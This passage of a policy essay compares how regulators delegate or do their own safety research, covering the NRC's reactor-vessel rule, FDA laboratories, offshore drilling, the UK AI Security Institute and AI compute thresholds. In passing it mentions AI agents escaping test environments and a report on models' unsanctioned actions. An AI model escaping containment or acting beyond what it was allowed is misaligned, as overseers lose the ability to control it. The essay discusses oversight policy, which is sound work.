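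The market may also be too small for competition to work. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that, with so few, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A firm with two of the five as customers could lose half its income by offending one. Verifiers could also work for smaller developers, insurers and business customers, but testing a hospital's chatbot may not prepare a firm to test whether a model would help with biological weapons.

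Few people are qualified to do these audits now. Legally requiring developers to buy them should attract more, but the requirement may take effect before those people are ready, as the errors in New York City's audits of hiring software suggest. A regulator could start by requiring audits for a few risks and add others as auditors prove their skill. Many early auditors would probably come from the developers, so rules on moving between developers and auditing firms would matter, though strict rules could leave almost nobody to hire.

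Delegation can also leave the government knowing less. Staff who only read other people's conclusions get no practice in testing models, and private firms may treat their methods as trade secrets. Hadfield and Clark could answer that governments already lack this knowledge. A regulator could require firms to hand over their raw results and send some of its own staff to work alongside them. It would also need to do some of the testing itself, or its staff would gradually lose the ability to use the results.

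### The least a regulator must know

A regulator does not need to know everything its delegates know, or delegation would have no purpose. The MAX case suggests a minimum:

- Which parts of a product are new or could cause a disaster, so that it can decide what to keep. For an AI developer, this might include a new way for agents to reach the internet.
- When those parts change. The FAA had information about MCAS, but it was out of date.
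- Which assumptions the safety claim depends on. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, and a developer might assume that staff will act on an alert within an hour.
- How to repeat some of the delegates' checks, and what a wrong answer looks like.
- What worries the delegates. They need a way to tell the regulator without asking their employer first.

Repeating checks would require the most staff. If six developers each had 50 outside auditors, a regulator would need about 60 similarly skilled people to repeat a fifth of their work. Repeating 5% would take 15 people, which is realistic for the AI Office, but would miss more errors. The other tasks require fewer people, but at least some must be senior enough to recognise a dangerous change in a long document. Their managers must also be willing to act on what they find, which FAA managers sometimes were not.

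### Why famous failures mislead

The MAX and the credit-rating agencies are well known because they failed. Delegated checks that go well rarely get long reports, so a collection of famous cases will make delegation look worse than it is. Delegation also looks worse when most of the work is delegated. In 2018 four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If that work were as reliable as the work the regulator kept, it would still contain about 94% of the mistakes.

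Regulators that do the checking themselves also fail, as the nuclear regulator did at Davis-Besse. In 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked Boeing 787, and American accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment and missed this omission.

A fair comparison would start from ordinary cases. Independent engineers could check random samples of the decisions the FAA delegated and those it made itself, without knowing who made each one. They would need to compare decisions of similar difficulty, because a regulator that delegates sensibly keeps the hardest ones and so may make more mistakes per decision than the companies it supervises.

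## Case histories of regulators that did their own research

A regulator can repeat a company's checks to find out whether the company met a safety limit, but it needs research to find out whether the limit is right. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has an office of scientists and engineers who do this kind of research. Their study of one kind of reactor accident led to a new rule in 2010.

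### How a study changed a reactor rule

A reactor vessel is the thick steel container that holds a reactor's fuel and cooling water. Neutrons from the fuel gradually make the steel brittle. If cold water suddenly cools a brittle vessel while the pressure is high, a small flaw could grow into a crack through the wall. Engineers call this pressurized thermal shock. The NRC could not rule out such a failure and declared it an unresolved safety issue in December 1981, according to the NRC's *Pressurized Thermal Shock*. In July 1985 it approved a rule that limited how brittle a vessel could become.

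An owner whose vessel was going to exceed the limit had to slow the radiation damage, change the plant, heat the steel to restore its toughness, or show by further analysis that the vessel was still safe. The NRC's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) explains that the limit needed review because owners wanted to run their reactors beyond their original 40-year licences. No vessel was due to exceed the limit within that period, but some probably would in the extra years.

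The research office's study modelled three plants in detail. It combined estimates of how often a plant suddenly cools, how cold and pressurised the vessel then gets, and whether a flaw would grow through the wall. The researchers used steel from the vessels of cancelled plants to learn what flaws real vessels contain. They concluded that the accident was much less likely than the NRC had thought. *Technical Basis for Revision of the Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) Screening Limit* (EricksonKirk, Junge and colleagues, 2007) attributes the difference to pessimistic assumptions in the 1980s analysis. Such assumptions compound, so an analyst who overstates each of three probabilities threefold and multiplies them gets a risk 27 times too high.

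The NRC kept the 1985 limit and added a looser one that owners of existing plants could apply to use.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1981 | NRC declares thermal shock an unresolved safety issue |
| 1985 | First rule |
| May 2006 | Research office completes its summary of the new study |
| 2007–2008 | Two rounds of public comment |
| January 2010 | NRC publishes the alternative rule |
| 2014–2015 | Palisades plant applies to use it and gets approval |
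| 2018 | Research office publishes the technical basis for guidance on the rule |

All 59 comments on the two drafts came from the industry, the kind of one-sided record that Wagner's theory of information capture predicts. Commenters wanted the NRC to drop a requirement to compare each vessel's predicted brittleness with measurements of steel samples. They argued that any mismatch would probably be due to an error in describing the sample. NRC staff had evidence that steel might become brittle faster than predicted after very long exposure, so they kept the requirement and used three statistical tests instead of one. They accepted a request to let owners account for errors in measuring flaws, provided the NRC approved each owner's method. Officials without research of their own would have struggled to judge which of these arguments was sound.

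The rule also requires owners to count the flaws in their own vessel to check that the study applies to it. For one range of flaw sizes, the limit is 166.7 flaws per 1,000 inches of weld. An owner that found 30 flaws in 200 inches (150 per 1,000) would be within the limit, but one that found 40 (200 per 1,000) would have to give the NRC more information. The NRC can also use the counts to decide whether to re-examine the study.

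In 1990 inspectors found cracks in the vessel lid at Quad Cities 2 in Illinois, a type of reactor that is not susceptible to thermal shock and that the new rule doesn't cover. Nobody had seen such cracks in the vulnerable part of the vessels that are susceptible, but the staff took the finding into account, and owners that use the rule must look for them. The NRC failed to do this kind of follow-up before workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse.

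Entergy (2014), which owned the Palisades plant in Michigan, applied to use the new rule, and the NRC agreed in November 2015. Beyond Nuclear (2015), a campaign group that had warned about the vessel for over a decade, accused the agency of rubber-stamping the request. No American vessel has ever failed from thermal shock, so counting failures before and after 2010 can't settle the argument. The case for the looser limit depends on the study and on the checks that came with it. The research also gave the industry a result it wanted, whereas a finding that the 1985 limit was too lax would have cost plant owners money and probably met much more resistance.

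### The FDA's laboratories

The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, has laboratories that test products and develop new tests. In early 2008, patients were having severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner, although the drug had passed the standard tests. FDA scientists and outside researchers found that some batches contained a cheaper substance that behaved like heparin in those tests. The FDA published new screening methods in March, and the body that sets American quality standards for medicines added new tests within months. The standard tests had been a proxy for purity, and scientists needed laboratory work to discover that the proxy had failed and to develop a replacement.

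A few months earlier, an expert panel had concluded that the FDA's science was too weak for its mission. The FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007) found that the number of staff paid from the general budget had stayed about the same for two decades while their workload grew. Scientists in key fields left at twice the rate of those at other agencies. The FDA's methods for evaluating medicines had barely changed in half a century, and its computer system for imports could not distinguish road salt from table salt. Inspectors still wrote reports by hand and inspected food plants once every 10 years at best, according to CIDRAP News' *Report says stingy funding has put FDA in crisis* (2007).

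The panel's one possible exception was some of the drug and device reviews that companies fund through fees. Application fees fund decisions on applications, but nobody has to pay for research that might help with a future problem. A regulator funded by AI developers could likewise end up with enough people to read safety frameworks but too few to invent new tests.

The panel had been asked to review only the FDA's science, but it decided that it could not separate the science from the budget. Scientists reviewing a scientific agency might be expected to ask for more money, but earlier reviews had found similar problems. The panel noted that the FDA had seldom followed those reviews' recommendations.

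This time the FDA changed more, and the FDA Science Board's *Mission Possible* (2015) praised the changes since 2007 as "extensive, transformative, and laudable". The FDA had created an office for its chief scientist, obtained more money and begun building Sentinel, a system that searches health records such as insurance claims for signs that a product is harming people. But much of the agency's work on toxic substances still relied on decades-old methods. Congress had also passed a major food-safety law that would cost the FDA almost $600 million to carry out, but had provided only a fraction of the money.

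The Science Board advises the FDA, and a senior vice-president of the drug company Pfizer helped write the 2015 review. Most of the progress the review described was new offices, powers and programmes, which are outputs. It also praised faster drug reviews, but their speed doesn't measure safety. Sentinel is more useful for judging whether the FDA's decisions protect people, because it monitors products for harm after they go on sale.

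### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped from the Macondo well beneath it. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which also leased out the seabed and collected the government's oil revenue. The number of producing wells in deep Gulf waters rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. When the rig exploded, the MMS had about 60 inspectors for the whole Gulf.

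The MMS had left many technical decisions to the industry. It did not require a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a sealed well is keeping oil and gas out. The crew's misreading of that test was a major cause of the blowout. The MMS's parent department had relied on the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, when developing its safety rules. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* quotes the official inquiry's criticism that the association's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could easily meet.

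That inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reported in January 2011. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk at the well, at least seven of which saved time. The MMS had approved one of the nine, a plan to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

The MMS could have learned from earlier accidents. Companies in the Gulf reported losing control of a well 79 times between 1996 and 2009. But when the MMS proposed to collect more data on incidents, companies objected to the cost, the White House budget office agreed with them, and the MMS dropped the plan. No law required companies to report near misses. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported.

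The Interior Department's inspector general found that oil-drilling inspectors were overwhelmed, insufficiently trained and without official procedures for some crucial decisions, according to SEJ's *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray*. During the BP spill, senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the effort to contain it, and both said they would hire a major oil company, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

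More expertise would not have solved all of the MMS's problems. The agency had wanted better incident data but lost the argument over cost, and its duty to raise revenue gave it a reason to approve drilling quickly. The National Commission therefore recommended an independent safety agency funded by industry fees, with a director appointed for a fixed term and pay scales like the NRC's. It also wanted the government to develop its own ability to assess the risks of difficult wells.

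The government adopted part of this. It separated revenue collection from the rest of the MMS in 2010 and put leasing and safety in separate bureaus in 2011. Companies now had to run a documented safety management system, which the MMS had tried to require under several administrations. Inspectors could no longer inspect a former employer. The reformed agency asked for $100 million more and hoped to hire 200 inspectors, engineers and scientists, but its director later told Congress that the number of inspectors was "nowhere near where we need to be", according to the American Geosciences Institute. Oceana (2011), an environmental group, complained that deepwater drilling had returned to its old level without a major increase in inspectors or any new safety law from Congress.

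### What the UK institute's findings have changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year but no enforcement powers, so its findings can matter only if a company or a minister acts on them. Its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister on AI, which gives it a direct route to ministers. In describing its work, AISI says it informs policymakers and supports companies' safety decisions, but it does not name a law or safeguard that changed as a result.

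Company statements connect some safeguard changes to AISI's work. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and that some reports had led to engineering fixes. OpenAI's 2026 update to GPT-5.5's safeguards also followed an AISI finding, but AISI could not check the final version. The NRC's thermal-shock rule legally required later checks, whereas AISI depends on the company's help to do them.

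AISI's findings are harder to connect to a law, because as of autumn 2026 Britain had none on frontier models. Ministers may have altered other policies after private briefings, but outsiders cannot tell which briefing led to which decision. It is fair to conclude that AISI has improved some companies' safeguards, but its effect on policy is unknown.

AISI can learn a lot without legal powers. Companies let it test models before release, partly because they get free expert testing. It can study open-weight models without permission, and it has priority access to the government's most powerful computers. It also funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. But it cannot demand the internal emails, security logs or records of cancelled tests that would show how a company makes decisions.

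### A research centre for an enforcer

The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville in 2023. The centre belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and mainly helps another Commission department enforce the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms and search engines. Its researchers study how platforms recommend and moderate content, examine the risk assessments that companies must submit, and help officials with inspections and requests for information.

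Under this arrangement, the researchers' work is backed by a legal power to demand information, which AISI lacks. If a platform claims that its recommendation system does not push harmful videos to teenagers, the researchers can run test accounts to check, and the Commission can legally demand the company's data and explanations. If the company's answer makes no technical sense, the Commission can ask a better follow-up question. But the Commission's case announcements generally do not separate the centre's contribution from the rest of the investigation, so it is hard to tell how often the centre's research has changed the outcome.

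The AI Office could likewise ask the Joint Research Centre to study a problem that appears in several companies' answers, such as agents that escape from test environments, while its own staff pursue the individual cases. Companies might say less to researchers who work for the body that can fine them, just as pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the FAA.

### Revising the compute thresholds

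Frontier AI laws already contain computing thresholds that research could improve. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold.

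Both numbers date from 2023. According to the Commission, 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. The American executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26, above any model then known, so that its reporting duty would apply to the next generation. California later used the same figure. Neither number is based on a measurement of when models become dangerous. Legislators used computing power because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

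Training methods have since weakened the link between computing power and danger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability about every eight months up to 2023. If that rate continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. And a model can solve harder problems by generating more text before it answers, which uses computing power that a training threshold does not cover.

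A developer's newest model may use less training computation than an older, weaker one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. The thresholds still identify most of the companies that spend heavily on frontier models, but they are more likely to miss a company that copies the leaders cheaply.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It does not appear to have done so. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. In 2025, after a consultation, the Commission raised a related figure, the number of operations that suggests a model counts as general-purpose at all, from 10^22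 in its draft guidelines to 10^23.

In California, only the legislature can change the number, after considering the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. President Trump rescinded the US executive order in January 2025, before it was ever revised. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating its value. Replacing it would matter here because lowering the number cannot correct for computing that happens after training.

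A regulator could study the choice of threshold as the NRC studied brittle steel, by testing models above and below the threshold. Suppose the regulator tested 100 models and experts judged 20 of them dangerous.

| Rule for deciding which models to cover | Dangerous models covered (of 20) | Harmless models covered (of 80) | Models to test each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | 12 | 5 | 0 |
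| More than 10^25 operations | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous ability in a test | 19 | 4 | 100 |
| More than 10^25 operations and dangerous ability in a test | 17 | 2 | 48 |

*Invented numbers.*

The last rule looks attractive on these results because it would cover almost as many dangerous models as testing every model, with about half the work. But the regulator would have to repeat the study often to keep the threshold current. The NRC took 44 months to turn a completed summary of its research into a final rule. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, an AI threshold that took as long to revise would be about 45 times too high when it took effect. A delegated act can be quicker, but only if officials already have the test results when they start.

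### Where to put the researchers

Speed is one obstacle, but regulators can also ignore research, as the FDA did with most of its earlier reviews, and companies can influence it by deciding who gets access. An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to play down problems. AISI's public report on unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models suggests that it has not simply given in to this pressure, although outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish.

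There is a good case for keeping researchers outside the regulator. They can conclude that a rule does not work without criticising their own employer, and companies may tell more to researchers who cannot impose fines. An outside institute may have more freedom to set salaries, and it can serve several regulators. California and New York, for example, could share one laboratory instead of competing for the same few experts. Crises pulled staff at the FDA's food-safety centres away from long studies, and urgent cases are less likely to do this at an outside institute.

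The main drawback is that a regulator can easily overlook another organisation's findings. The United States has a partial remedy in transport. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty for AI regulators would create a dated public record of which findings they had acted on, without forcing them to accept bad research.
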